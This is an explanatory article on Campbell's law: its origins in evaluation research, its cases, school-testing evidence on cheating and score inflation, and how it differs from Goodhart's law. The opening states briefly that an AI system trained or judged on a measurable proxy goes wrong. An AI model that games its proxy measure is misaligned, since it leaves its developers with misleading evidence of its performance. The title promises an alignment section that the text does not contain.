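# Campbell's law: how quantitative indicators are corrupted, and its use in AI alignment

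## What Campbell wrote and why

Campbell's law is the claim that the more people base decisions on a statistic, the stronger the incentive to tamper with it and the more it distorts the activity it tracks. It is named after Donald T. Campbell (1916–1996), an American social psychologist who studied how to tell whether public policies work. According to the National Academy of Sciences' short biographical page, *Donald T. Campbell*, he believed that experiments could improve such policies. Critics of school testing have long cited his law. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have used it to argue that a system will go wrong if its developers train or judge it on a measurable stand-in for their goal.

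### Evaluation research and its numbers

In the 1960s the United States government launched a wave of social and educational programmes as part of the Great Society, President Lyndon Johnson's domestic agenda. One was Head Start, which prepared poor children for school. Many of the programmes came with mandates to evaluate them, and evaluation grew rapidly, according to *The Past, the Present, and Possible Futures of Social Psychology and Evaluation* (Mark, Donaldson and Bernadette Campbell, 2011). Donald Campbell came into the field more or less by accident. Edward Suchman's founding 1967 book on evaluation drew attention to Campbell's earlier work on experimental design, and people then sought Campbell out as an expert.

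Practitioners in the new field, called evaluation research, asked whether a programme had changed anything or whether the figures would have moved anyway. Campbell's *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) illustrates the difficulty with Connecticut, which cracked down on speeding after a record year for road deaths. Deaths then fell from 324 to 284, and the governor credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. But governors crack down after unusually bad years, which tend to be followed by more ordinary ones whatever anybody does. Campbell attributed part of the fall to this effect. He looked at several later years and at four comparable states before concluding that the crackdown had also done some good.

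All of that reasoning assumes that the death count is accurate. Evaluators needed many such counts, and a movement was growing to supply them. Noll (2004) traces it to a project for NASA, the American space agency, on how the space programme was affecting American society. The project's director, Raymond Bauer, probably coined the term "social indicators", which he used for all the statistics and other evidence that let people "assess where we stand and are going". The Congressional Research Service reported that the National Science Foundation expected to spend almost $5 million on social indicators research in the fiscal year 1973.

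A quantitative social indicator is a number that tracks the state of some part of society, such as a crime rate or an average test score. Most indicators are proxies, meaning that they stand in for a goal nobody can measure directly. *Lessons learned from the history of social indicators* defines an indicator in much the same way. For instance, nobody can count public safety, so a city counts reported crimes. The count can fall because there is less crime or because the police record less of it. Corruption pressure is the incentive to change a number without changing what it stands for, and it arises when decisions depend on the number.

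### The text of 1976

Campbell presented a version of his paper at a social psychology conference in Visegrád, Hungary, on 5–10 May 1974. Dartmouth College's Public Affairs Center issued it in December 1976, and *Evaluation and Program Planning* published the journal version (Campbell, 1979), so citations of the law give either 1976 or 1979. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) grant that Campbell arguably has priority over the economist Charles Goodhart, whose related law dates from 1975.

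Campbell (1976) states the law near the end of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, a long and mostly technical discussion. He observes that political decisions now regularly involve figures such as the unemployment and cost-of-living indices, and he suggests thinking of these figures as similar to votes. People try to rig elections because elections decide who holds office, and they have the same reason to manipulate a statistic that decides budgets or careers. Drawing on this comparison and on sociologists' studies of how public statistics are produced, he concludes that the greater an indicator's role in social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

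Campbell calls these "pessimistic laws", in the plural. The first is that using an indicator corrupts it, and the second is that using it distorts the activity it is meant to measure. Either can be true without the other. A police force that leaves complaints out of its records falsifies the crime rate, though it may patrol the streets as before. If it instead drops hard cases to work on easy ones, it changes the policing, though its records may still be accurate.

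Campbell hedged both claims. He wrote that they hold "at least for the U.S. scene" and described his evidence as "predominantly anecdotal", though he took it seriously. The claims are also less precise than the word "law" suggests. Campbell said that corruption increases as an indicator is used more, but he offered no way to measure either use or corruption and no estimate of how fast one rises with the other.

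### Earlier versions of the idea

Both halves appear in looser form in the 1969 article. Campbell warned there that anyone who wants to turn official records into social indicators must expect "politically motivated changes in record keeping" once the public starts using them that way. He used an example from Chicago to show how far police records could stray from the facts. Recorded petty thefts rose sharply when Orlando Wilson reorganised the city's police. Wilson had predicted the rise, because he was also reforming the record keeping and many complaints had previously gone unrecorded. Recorded homicides hardly changed. Campbell noted that some measures are less susceptible than others, and a homicide is presumably harder to leave out of the records than a petty theft.

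An early form of the second law appears two pages later. Campbell wrote that relying on social indicators will tend to "make the indicators themselves the goal of social action", and that legislators will be tempted to change the indicator rather than the problem behind it. He gave the example of a 1900 change in German divorce law. It shifted the divorce rate, but this didn't mean that marriages had become happier or even more stable. The rate had become a less accurate measure of marital discord.

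Two years later Campbell was less sure which way the effect would run. He wrote *Methods for the Experimenting Society* for conferences in 1971, and a journal printed it in its original form in 1991. In it he stressed that an indicator's validity, meaning how well it reflects the thing it stands for, is likely to change once decisions focus on it. "Dead records", which nobody expected to attract attention, might differ in quality from records under public scrutiny. Officials might keep the scrutinised records better, or "more defensively and biasedly". Campbell proposed an experiment to find out, in which researchers would visit half of the government agencies with regional headquarters in Chicago and copy their records, then compare the quality of records at visited and unvisited agencies a year later. By 1976 he had settled on the pessimistic answer, and he supported it with a set of cases.

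### Four of his cases

The first case compares Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. Elaborate precautions protected the vote count, while the census had only a few, which were easy to evade. Yet people in the region distrusted the vote and widely trusted the census, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, whereas politicians had until recently made little use of the census. The case illustrates the first law, corruption of the indicator, and it makes the comparison needed to support a claim that more use brings more corruption, because one number was heavily used and the other was not. But the evidence is thin, since Campbell relied on the reputation of the two counts rather than any measure of their errors, and he conceded that the census missed many young black men. His claim that politicians had made little use of the census is also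 hard to reconcile with his 1969 article, which praised the country for conducting censuses that can cost a state seats in Congress.

Police clearance rates illustrate both laws. A clearance rate is the proportion of crimes that the police solve, and in some places officials and the public judged departments by it. Campbell took the details from a 1966 book by the sociologist Jerome Skolnick. Officers could raise the rate by not recording a citizen's complaint, or by recording it only after they had solved the crime. These evasions distort only the rate itself, and they are hard to detect because no independent record of the complaints exists.

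The damage spread to the courts through plea bargaining, in which a defendant pleads guilty in return for an agreement with the prosecutor and the court on the crime and the punishment. A burglar caught in the act can offer to confess to earlier burglaries that the police have not solved. Each confession improves the clearance rate, and in return the police get him a lighter punishment, so confessing to more crimes can shorten his sentence. Skolnick believed that in many cases the burglar was confessing to crimes he had not committed. If so, the police were also closing cases while the real burglars were still free.

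Campbell's Soviet material shows the second law at work with hardly any lying. He drew on studies by David Granick and Joseph Berliner of industrial production targets. Before planners set such targets, the total value of a factory's output, its total weight and the number of items had all been useful summaries of productivity. Each one failed as an official goal:

| Official goal | What factories did |
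|---|---|
| Monetary value | Made a single product, to avoid the interruption of retooling |
| Weight | Made their heaviest item, such as the largest nails |
| Number of items | Made their easiest item, such as the smallest nails |

The country got too many goods that nobody needed and too few of the goods people did need. A manager's report of a hundred tons of large nails might have been accurate, but the weight was no longer a sign that the factory was doing well. Campbell thought this literature showed that the problem "may be a universal one", although he had restricted his own claim to the United States.

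Campbell's last case is the body count in Vietnam. Early in the war, American and South Vietnamese estimates of enemy casualties were unbelievably large, and nobody could verify them. The Pentagon under Robert McNamara, a defence secretary known for his faith in quantitative management, sensibly introduced a stricter measure that counted only the bodies the enemy left on the battlefield. But commanders then began to use the count to judge particular battalions, so units began to aim for bodies to count, which competed with older aims such as holding territory. Because the guerrillas included men and women of many ages, soldiers had wide latitude in deciding whom to count.

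Campbell saw both laws in the body count, which lost its value as a guide to the war and changed how soldiers fought. He also blamed it for the conduct of Lieutenant William Calley at My Lai, where American soldiers massacred Vietnamese villagers in 1968. This is a strong claim, and Campbell cited no evidence about Calley's motives. The body count was harder to fake than the estimates it replaced, but it still distorted what soldiers did. Better verification therefore addresses the first law, the corruption of the indicator, but may not prevent the second, the distortion of the behavior being measured.

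### His remedies

Campbell still wanted governments to measure the results of their programs. He called the corruption of indicators one of the major problems that evaluators had to solve, and he expected it to grow as quantitative evaluation spread. Picciotto describes him as having a "life-long commitment to rigorous evaluation". His ideal, which he named the experimenting society, was a country that tries out reforms, measures their results in several ways and abandons the reforms that fail.

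Campbell began with cases where someone had caught the corruption. In Texarkana, where contractors earned money according to pupils' gains on a test, an outside evaluator discovered that they were teaching the answers. In a later experiment in Seattle, the teachers' union kept watch for such abuses. Campbell wanted institutions to provide these checks instead of leaving them to chance. His 1969 article had already sketched an arrangement in which the opposition party could add its own indicators and both parties could audit the basic records. He also wanted evaluators to collect the judgements of staff, clients and local observers, and to treat any figures these contradicted as suspect until they understood why.

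Campbell also proposed studying indicators that seem to resist distortion, such as the census and the cost-of-living index. The index is an awkward example for him because he had just listed it among the statistics already used to make decisions, so heavy use evidently doesn't always corrupt an indicator. In 1971 he had suggested that protection might come from bureaucracies with separate lines of authority, duplicate records and offices that check one another. Elections were his model there too. Registration lists, signed records of who voted and poll watchers from rival parties were all added to correct earlier problems.

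He also favoured using several indicators at once, with everyone aware that each is imperfect, but he acknowledged that V. F. Ridgway had doubted this would help. Ridgway's 1956 essay on performance measures, which the accounting professor James R. Martin summarises, starts with the problems of single measures. A public employment office rated its interviewers by how many interviews they held, so they rushed the interviews and found few people jobs. Changing the measure may not fix this, as Campbell reported that when such offices rated staff by the number of people placed, the staff concentrated on the applicants who were easiest to place.

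Ridgway objected to using several measures together because workers must then judge for themselves whether a gain on one is worth a loss on another. Managers can remove that choice by combining the measures into a single weighted score, but when the Air Force tried this, morale fell, crews became antagonistic toward each other and communication became distorted.

Most of Ridgway's examples concern people whose own performance is under review, and Campbell had different advice for that situation. He asked methodologists to refuse to evaluate individual administrators, pupils or welfare recipients, and to evaluate only policies that any competent administrator could adopt. He thought this was morally right, and he also confessed to "cowardice", since people whose careers depend on an evaluation can sabotage it. Several imperfect indicators might well work better for judging a programme than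 for judging its staff. But the staff would have to believe that they were not being judged along with the programme, and Campbell admitted that in the American political climate an evaluation of a programme became an evaluation of the agency and its directors.

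## Evidence from school testing

Researchers can test Campbell's law better in schools than in most other institutions because they can check the indicator. They can give the same children a second maths test to check the first result, whereas nobody could recount the enemy dead in Vietnam. Many school tests are also high-stakes, meaning that the results bring rewards or penalties for pupils, teachers or schools.

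### The Texarkana contractors

Campbell's own example from education was Texarkana, Arkansas, where contractors gave extra lessons, with teaching machines and individualised instruction, to children who had fallen behind. The contractors taught the children the answers to the test. When the evaluator exposed this, they argued that the agreed goal was a higher score on that one test and that they had delivered it.

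Campbell recognised in this defence the philosophical doctrine that a concept means nothing beyond the procedure for measuring it. On that view, "achievement" is the score, and nothing went wrong in Texarkana. Most people thought the episode was a scandal, presumably because they wanted the children to learn and had taken the score as a sign of learning. They were less sure about the milder practice of tutoring pupils on similar questions from other tests, which was still under debate when Campbell wrote.

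Campbell thought achievement tests might be valuable indicators as long as teachers teach normally and aim at general competence. Once the score becomes the goal, he argued, the tests no longer measure what pupils know, and they distort the teaching. He had also heard rumours of subtler tricks. A contractor could run the first test in a way that kept scores low, so that the later gain looked larger, or accept only the pupils with the lowest first scores, some of whom had merely had a bad day and would improve without help.

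The Texarkana pupils may still have learned something, but their scores could no longer be used to determine how much. RAND (1971), an American research organisation, reviewed eight programmes of this kind, including Texarkana's, and reported that pupils seemed more self-reliant and more interested in learning than those in regular classrooms.

### Detecting score inflation

Score inflation is a rise in test scores larger than the rise in what pupils know. It can happen without fraud, because a test contains only a small sample of the possible questions on a subject, and teachers learn what kinds of questions to expect. For example, if a test always shows fractions as slices of a pie, a teacher who drills pupils on pie questions will raise their scores, though the pupils may not understand fractions shown any other way.

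To detect score inflation, researchers compare results on the high-stakes test with results on a no-stakes test of the same subject that pupils haven't been prepared for. Pupils who have learned the subject should do about equally well on both. A gap suggests inflation, but it can also arise because the second test is harder or covers different topics, or because pupils don't try on a test that doesn't count.

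Suspicion that test scores were inflated grew in the late 1980s, when J. J. Cannell reported that almost every American state claimed to be above average. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) looked for inflation directly in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*. They studied a large, poor urban district that had used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986 and a similar one from 1987. In 1990 they gave the old test again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

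The researchers reported scores as grade equivalents, in which 3.7 is the score of an average pupil seven months into third grade and each tenth is a month of schooling. In 1986 the median school scored 4.25 in maths on the old test. The score fell to 3.7 when the district switched to the new test, then climbed back to 4.3 by 1990. On the old test, however, the median school scored only 3.83 in 1990, about four months lower than in 1986. The old test also compared pupils with an earlier and easier national sample. After correcting for that, the researchers put the median school about six months lower on the old test than on the new one.

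The same gap appeared when individual pupils took both tests. Their median maths score was at the 67th percentile nationally on the district's test and at the 51st on the old one. Another group took a test that the researchers had written to cover the same content as the district's test in a different format, with some open-ended questions. These pupils scored 15 percentile points lower in maths on this test than on the district's, even after the researchers adjusted for the harder format.

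To check whether the children had simply tried less hard, the researchers gave another group a parallel version of the district's current test, also without consequences. The results came within two percentile points of the official ones. These pupils had taken the real test a few weeks earlier, so practice may have hidden some loss of effort, but it is unlikely to have hidden a loss of 15 points.

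The reading results were less consistent. Reading scores fell by eight months when the district switched tests and hardly rose afterwards, and by 1990 the median school did about as well on the old test as on the new one. This makes some sense if scores become inflated as teachers get used to a particular test, since scores that hardly rose would have little inflation. But the researchers had not predicted that reading scores would fail to recover, and they didn't explain it.

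*Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of this line of research, calls the evidence for score inflation "less than abundant" and objects that this study concerns an unidentified district and unidentified tests. The objection is fair, because nobody outside the project can check the results or repeat the study. But the researchers had little choice, since one of their main districts withdrew weeks before the testing, citing the political risk of being identified. They also called their findings preliminary, and they studied only one grade in one district.

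### Cheating in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers who falsified test results in the Chicago public schools. They had every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 8 gave on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam, from 1993 to 2000.

They looked for two signs of cheating. One is a large gain that vanishes the next year, because pupils whose teacher has corrected their answers haven't learned anything they can use later. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against other classes, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculated

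(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

where next year's rank follows the same pupils. A class in the middle both years scores 0.5. One that ranks at 0.95 and then drops to 0.10 scores about 1.7.

The other sign is an unusual pattern of answers. A teacher in a hurry may fill in the same run of answers for many pupils, or a class may get the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong. Either sign can appear without cheating, but in ordinary classrooms the two are only weakly correlated. Jacob and Levitt therefore counted how many more classrooms showed both signs than this weak correlation would predict, and they attributed the excess to cheating. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5 percent of elementary classrooms each year.

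The true rate of cheating is probably higher. When the researchers altered six answers for half the pupils in a class, as a cheating teacher might, their method detected the change less than 60 percent of the time. It wrongly identified a simulated good teacher with similar gains as a cheat in only 2 percent of cases.

In spring 2002 the school district let the researchers check their suspicions of cheating by retesting more than 100 classrooms a few weeks after the official exam, under conditions that prevented cheating. The table gives average reading gains since the previous spring, in test points. The citywide average gain on the official exam was 14.3 points.

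| Classrooms | Gain on the official exam | Gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Suspicious answers but no large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 |
| Large gain but normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths together) | 14.5 | 12.2 |

Classes suspected of cheating lost more than half of their gain, while classes with apparently good teachers kept all of theirs. This is a very clear demonstration of the first law, the corruption of the indicator.

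Jacob and Levitt could also test Campbell's vague claim that more use of an indicator brings more corruption. Before 1996 Chicago used the scores mainly to tell parents and teachers how a child was doing. The district then began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and a school that failed to improve could lose its entire staff. It also required pupils in certain grades to reach a minimum score before moving up. In a classroom whose pupils scored one standard deviation below the average, the probation policy raised the likelihood of cheating by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion rule by about 0.65. These increases are substantial because the study's strict definition of cheating flagged only 1.1 percent of classrooms on any one subject test.

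Classrooms with average or better pupils showed no increase in cheating. All of Chicago had started to use the scores more, but low scores threatened only some teachers. Campbell's wording ties corruption to how much a society uses an indicator, whereas in Chicago it depended more on what each teacher stood to lose.

Cheating also depended on opportunity. Teachers who gave the exam to their own pupils were about 50 percent more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65 percent less likely in classrooms that combined several grades, probably because the teacher would have had to falsify more than one exam. Jacob and Levitt thought that ordinary exam security could greatly reduce this kind of cheating at fairly low cost.

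### Changes in what schools do

Schools can also raise scores without altering answer sheets, by changing how they treat pupils. This is an example of the second law, the distortion of the activity itself. Jacob and Levitt cite studies in which schools shifted effort away from untested subjects and placed more children in special education. Other studies found that schools were especially likely to suspend disruptive pupils during testing periods, or that they tried to raise scores by getting children to eat more calories on test days, which did no obvious harm.

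Judging a school by the proportion of pupils who reach a pass mark creates another distortion, because the school gets no credit for improving a child who is already well above the mark or one who will still fall short. It gains most from helping pupils just below the mark. Chicago teachers who cheated were most likely to do so for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, which fits the incentives of the probation rule. An honest teacher under the same rule has the same reason to spend more time on those pupils and less on the weakest.

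Koretz and colleagues likewise concluded that teachers in their district must have been concentrating on material specific to the test. But they inferred this from the scores, and the gap between scores on two tests can't show what teachers gave up to prepare for one of them.

### Gains on measures without stakes

The evidence so far supports Campbell's law. But high stakes might corrupt test scores and still lead pupils to learn more. To find out whether they do, researchers need an outcome that schools are not rewarded for.

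Researchers in the United States use the National Assessment of Educational Progress to check the results of state and local exams. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement*, Dee and Jacob (2011) used it to study the 2001 federal law that required states to test pupils every year and hold schools responsible for the results. Some states already had such a system, so the law changed less for them. Dee and Jacob compared the changes in scores in those states with the changes in states where the system was new.

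By 2007 No Child Left Behind had raised fourth-grade maths scores by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to take an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 59th. Eighth-grade maths also improved, particularly among groups that had traditionally done badly, but fourth-grade reading did not. *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Students, Teachers, and Schools* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) describes the maths gains as strongest among disadvantaged children, which makes it unlikely that schools simply abandoned them. The gains on the national test were probably real, since the states weren't rewarding schools for results on it. They don't show that scores on the states' own tests were accurate, because the state scores may have risen by much more.

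An experiment in India produced stronger evidence for incentives. For *Teacher Performance Pay*, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011) randomly assigned 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh to three equal groups. Teachers in the first group earned bonuses for their own pupils' test score gains, those in the second for their whole school's gains, and those in the third earned none. The average bonus was about 3 percent of a year's salary. Teachers were rewarded for gains by pupils at any level of ability, so they had no pass mark to aim at.

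After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. Taken alone, these figures could be inflated, because teachers earned bonuses for raising them. But the pupils also did better in science and social studies, which carried no bonus. Muralidharan and Sundararaman found gains on questions that required understanding as well as on mechanical ones. They also looked for signs that teachers were gaming the scheme and found none.

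Other trials of teacher bonuses were less successful. Muralidharan and Sundararaman mention two in the United States that had no effect on learning, and one in Kenya where the gains in scores did not last after the programme ended. The researchers in Kenya suspected that teachers had worked to raise short-term scores. This may be right, but the effects of almost all education programmes seem to fade after the programmes end.

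Even a real gain on a second test might not matter much to a child's life. Deming and Jennings (2012), in *Long-Run Impact of School Accountability On Educational Attainment and Earnings*, pointed out that neither higher scores nor evidence of cheating can show whether pupils end up better off. Deming, Cohodes and colleagues (2016), in *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings*, therefore followed pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s into adulthood. In schools at risk of being rated "Low Performing", scores on the high-stakes exams rose. Pupils from these schools were later more likely to have completed a four-year degree and earned more at age 25, which are outcomes the schools could not have coached them for.

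Texas also rewarded schools with higher ratings. The pressure to earn a higher rating had no overall effect, but the lowest-scoring pupils suffered large losses in education and earnings. One possible reason is that schools found ways to keep weak pupils out of the tested group, which Deming and Jennings list among the known distortions. Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* calls the Texas results "mixed", but an average would hide that the same system helped some children and did lasting damage to others.

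### Why the results differ

The size of the distortion varied across these studies. In the district that changed tests, the high-stakes maths score overstated achievement by roughly half a school year, while in reading the overstatement was sometimes close to zero. In Chicago, serious cheating occurred in about one classroom in twenty, and in Andhra Pradesh the researchers found no distortion.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman use a simple economic model that helps to explain the variation. A teacher spends t₁ hours on good teaching and t₂ hours on activities that mainly raise scores, such as drilling likely questions. What pupils learn (H) and what they score (P) are

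H = f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ + ε

P = g₁t₁ + g₂t₂ + φ

Here f₁ and f₂ are the amounts that an hour of each activity adds to learning, g₁ and g₂ are the amounts it adds to the score, and ε and φ are luck and other factors outside the teacher's control. The employer can see only P, so any bonus has to depend on P. If drilling adds more to the score than good teaching does (g₂ is larger than g₁), a bonus draws hours towards drilling, even when good teaching adds more to learning (f₁ is larger than f₂).

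Whether a bonus for test scores reduces pupils' learning depends on how hard the teacher was working before. Suppose that an hour of good teaching adds 2 units of learning and 1 point to the score, while an hour of drilling adds 1 unit of learning and 2 points. If a teacher who taught well for ten hours responds to the bonus by teaching well for four and drilling for six, her pupils' score rises from 10 to 16, but their learning falls from 20 to 14. If a colleague who taught well for only three hours switches to the same four and six, her pupils' score rises from 3 to 16 and their learning from 6 to 14.

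The score has become misleading in both classrooms. Before the bonus, a score of 16 would have meant 32 units of learning, and now it means 14. So the first law holds for both teachers, but the second teacher's pupils know more than twice as much as before. A policy can do some good even when the indicator it relies on has lost much of its accuracy.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman think rural India resembled the second case. About a quarter of primary teachers in India were absent on any given day, and fewer than half were doing any teaching. Exams also matter so much in Indian schools that preparing for them may not differ much from good teaching. The bonus didn't improve attendance, but teachers put in more effort when they were present. The model could also explain the disappointing American trials if those teachers had less room to increase their effort, though the trials weren't designed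 to test this.

### Whether corruption is inevitable

Some opponents of standardised testing conclude from Campbell's law that high stakes make corruption inevitable. Defenders reply that Campbell wanted governments to measure progress, and that the lesson of his law is to verify the scores.

The Chicago results support the claim that some teachers in a large system will inevitably cheat, since cheating increased even though the district never replaced the staff of an elementary school on probation. The national test results and the earnings of some Texas pupils suggest that scores don't inevitably become worthless and that pupils can benefit.

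Verification works against cheating. Chicago's retests identified the false gains, and the district used the results to discipline teachers, principals and other staff. Verification helps less against the inflation that Koretz and colleagues found. The pupils in their district could have filled in every answer themselves, in which case checking the answer sheets would have found nothing wrong. Officials have to give a different test to detect such inflation, and comparing the scores is informative only while teachers have no reason to prepare for the second test. If the state began to reward schools for that test as well, it would soon need a third test to detect inflation in the second.

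## How Campbell's law differs from Goodhart's law

People often sum up the trouble with high-stakes tests by saying that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure", and they call this Goodhart's law. The saying is close to Campbell's first law, that the indicator becomes corrupted. But the economist Charles Goodhart did not write it, and his own claim was about the money supply.

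### Goodhart's claim in 1975

Goodhart joined the Bank of England in 1968. Monetarist economists, led by Milton Friedman, wanted central banks to fight inflation by controlling the growth of money. This could work only if the demand for money, the amount people held at given levels of incomes and interest rates, was predictable. The Bank asked Goodhart to find out whether it was, and in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) he recalls finding a fairly stable relationship. His colleague L. D. Price concluded that equations for the demand for money were accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche quotes this conclusion in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* before re-examining it.

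Since 1939 the authorities had restricted bank lending more or less continuously. The Bank used Goodhart's results as one argument for lifting the restrictions, because a stable relationship would let it control the growth of money through interest rates alone. The restrictions ended in 1971, and *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) describes what followed as "troublesome and at times unhappy". In 1972 and 1973 broad money, which includes deposits that earn interest, grew far faster than his equation implied.

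Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the failure to the reform itself, which had freed banks to compete for deposits by offering better interest rates. At one point some customers could arguably profit by taking out a bank loan and depositing the money again. The equation for narrow money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main measure, kept working. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern in other developed countries, where the equation that failed worst was almost always the one for the central bank's preferred definition of money.

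Goodhart turned this observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a conference in Sydney. He wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In his memoir, he puts it more bluntly and says the regularity "will collapse". In another first-person account, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he describes the law as a "throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

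Margaret Thatcher's government soon provided another example in Britain. It made a target for broad money the centrepiece of its economic strategy, although the Bank had warned that the relationship was too unreliable. In the summer of 1980 the government removed a control on deposits that banks had learned to avoid by moving business elsewhere. When the business came back, broad money rose by nearly 5 percent in a month, more than double the Bank's forecast. It kept growing fast for several years, yet inflation fell about as quickly as the government had wanted.

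### Strathern's rewording

The popular wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the growing inspection of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that she was following Keith Hoskin, a writer on the history of accountability, and that her version is more general than Goodhart's. In her example of examination results, the more an upper-second-class degree becomes the expected result, the less it shows which students are better. This could happen without cheating, if students worked harder to meet the expectation.

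Strathern replaced Goodhart's "statistical regularity" with a "measure" and his "control" with a "target", and she left out "tend to". Her version is easier to remember, but it makes a claim about forecasting equations look like a claim about exams and league tables. In *‘Improving ratings’*, Strathern (1997) argues that auditing universities "jeopardizes the life it audits". This wider argument is closer to Campbell's second law, the distortion of the activity itself.

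### What fails, and whether anyone is gaming the number

In Goodhart's original case, a relationship between quantities failed. The Bank's forecasts would have been wrong even if it had counted every deposit correctly. Campbell's first law also covers cruder failures, such as a police force leaving complaints out of its records. His second law has no counterpart in Goodhart's sentence, which is about the collapse of a regularity, not about whether this harms the economy.

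The two laws overlap. Weight targets for Soviet factories corrupted weight as an indicator, as Campbell's law describes, and caused the statistical relationship between weight and productivity to collapse, as in Goodhart's law.

The two laws differ more clearly in their explanations. Campbell's explanation is corruption pressure, while Goodhart's is closer to the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a new policy changes how people behave, so relationships estimated under the old policy may no longer hold. This can happen even when nobody is trying to influence the number. In 1972, British banks were competing for customers and had no target to game, because Britain had no published money target until 1976.

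Goodhart later moved closer to Campbell's view. In *Goodhart's law* he says his law is more general than the Lucas critique because it also applies to the authorities. Officials who have set a target want to show that they have met it, so they may change their own behaviour or overlook manipulation by the people they regulate. When banks moved deposits out of reach of the controls, that also looked much like the corruption Campbell described. Gaming can therefore cause the failure Goodhart described, but the failure can also happen without it. Campbell's law, by contrast, requires people to respond to the incentive, though they may do so honestly, as a factory manager does by making heavier nails.

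### Who was first

Campbell presented his paper first, in May 1974. Goodhart presented his at the Sydney conference in July 1975, according to a Reserve Bank of Australia bibliography (1990), which identifies it as the first paper to mention Goodhart's law. Both papers were published in 1976, but Campbell had already published looser versions of both halves of his law in 1969.

Jeff Rodamar also concluded, in 2018, that Campbell came first. *Goodhart and Campbell converged independently because postwar technocratic governance created the conditions* reports his finding and mentions a second talk by Campbell in October 1974. It attributes the two laws' appearance at nearly the same time to decades of government by numerical targets, whose failures had become visible by the 1970s, but concedes that such explanations may be impossible to disprove. Campbell clearly had the idea that people now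 associate with Strathern's sentence first, but he did not anticipate Goodhart's narrower point about monetary equations, so each man has a fair claim to his own law.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant use "Goodhart effect" for any case in which optimising a proxy destroys its statistical relationship with the goal. They distinguish four mechanisms:

- **Regressional:** Choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, gives the example of basketball, where height goes with skill but the few best players are unlikely to be the few tallest.
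- **Extremal:** A relationship that holds in the ordinary range may break down at the extremes. Wind speed, for example, depends on height in one way near the ground and in another way higher up.
- **Causal:** The regulator, meaning whoever is using the proxy, breaks the relationship by intervening. Somebody who builds many windmills in a windy place may slow the wind.
- **Adversarial:** Another person or organisation, with different goals, breaks the relationship.

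Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law under the adversarial mechanism, the only one that needs a second party. The same act can be causal or adversarial, depending on whether the person who commits it is the one using the measure. A teacher who alters grades that only she uses to track her pupils damages her own measure, which is causal. The Chicago teachers who altered answer sheets were deceiving the district, which is adversarial.

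Goodhart's own case does not fit a single category. The authorities intervened with the 1971 reform, but banks pursuing their own aims caused the rest of the breakdown. Some of the international pattern may also be regressional. Central banks tended to pick whichever definition of money had the most stable record, and the best record among several is usually partly luck. This could explain why the chosen equations deteriorated so much, but not why the British one did worse than the equation the Bank had not chosen.

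### A model of Campbell's law

Manheim and Garrabrant also offer a small mathematical model of the adversarial case, which they label "Campbell's Law". The regulator has a goal G_R and a metric M_R, and the agent, the other party, has a goal G_A and a metric M_A:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

Here X is the error in the regulator's metric. The agent knows how the regulator will choose and selects cases with a high M_A before the regulator sees them.

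Suppose an education department approves any course that scores at least 2 on an evaluation. G_R is how much pupils learn from the course, X is the error in its score, and G_A is the contractor's profit from offering it. All three are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a negative number means below average.

If the contractor submits courses at random, about 7.9 percent of them pass. Their average score is about 2.64, of which 1.32 is learning and 1.32 is error. The correlation between score and learning is 0.71 across all courses but only 0.37 among those that pass. This is the regressional effect, and it appears even though nobody has gamed anything.

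The contractor takes advantage of the error. For any group of courses in which profit is independent of X, the correlation between G_A and M_A is

mean of X ÷ √(mean of X²)

Across all courses, the mean of X is 0, so the correlation is 0 and M_A is useless as a guide to profit. Among the courses that pass, the mean of X is 1.32 and the mean of X² is 2.32, so the correlation is about 0.87. The department's selection has made M_A a good guide to profit. Manheim and Garrabrant state that the correlation is zero over the full set whenever X is normally distributed, but this is true only if X also has a mean of zero. If the evaluation overrated courses by 1 on average, with the same spread, the correlation would be 0.71 before the department selected any courses.

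If the contractor submits only courses with M_A above 0, profit and error are either both above average or both below in every course he submits. Nearly all courses that pass have a positive error, so about 96 percent of approved courses now have above-average profit, compared with half before. Pupils lose nothing yet, since average learning in approved courses is still 1.32. But if he submits only courses with M_A above 1, he favours large errors. The average score the department sees for approved courses then rises slightly, to about 2.75, while average learning in them falls to about 1.0.

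This model represents Goodhart's law well but Campbell's law poorly, because the contractor only chooses among existing courses and doesn't change them. The pupils learn less because the department approves the wrong courses, whereas in Campbell's cases people changed the work itself. A model of Campbell's law must allow the agent's actions to change G_R, as the model of teaching hours in the Indian bonus study does.

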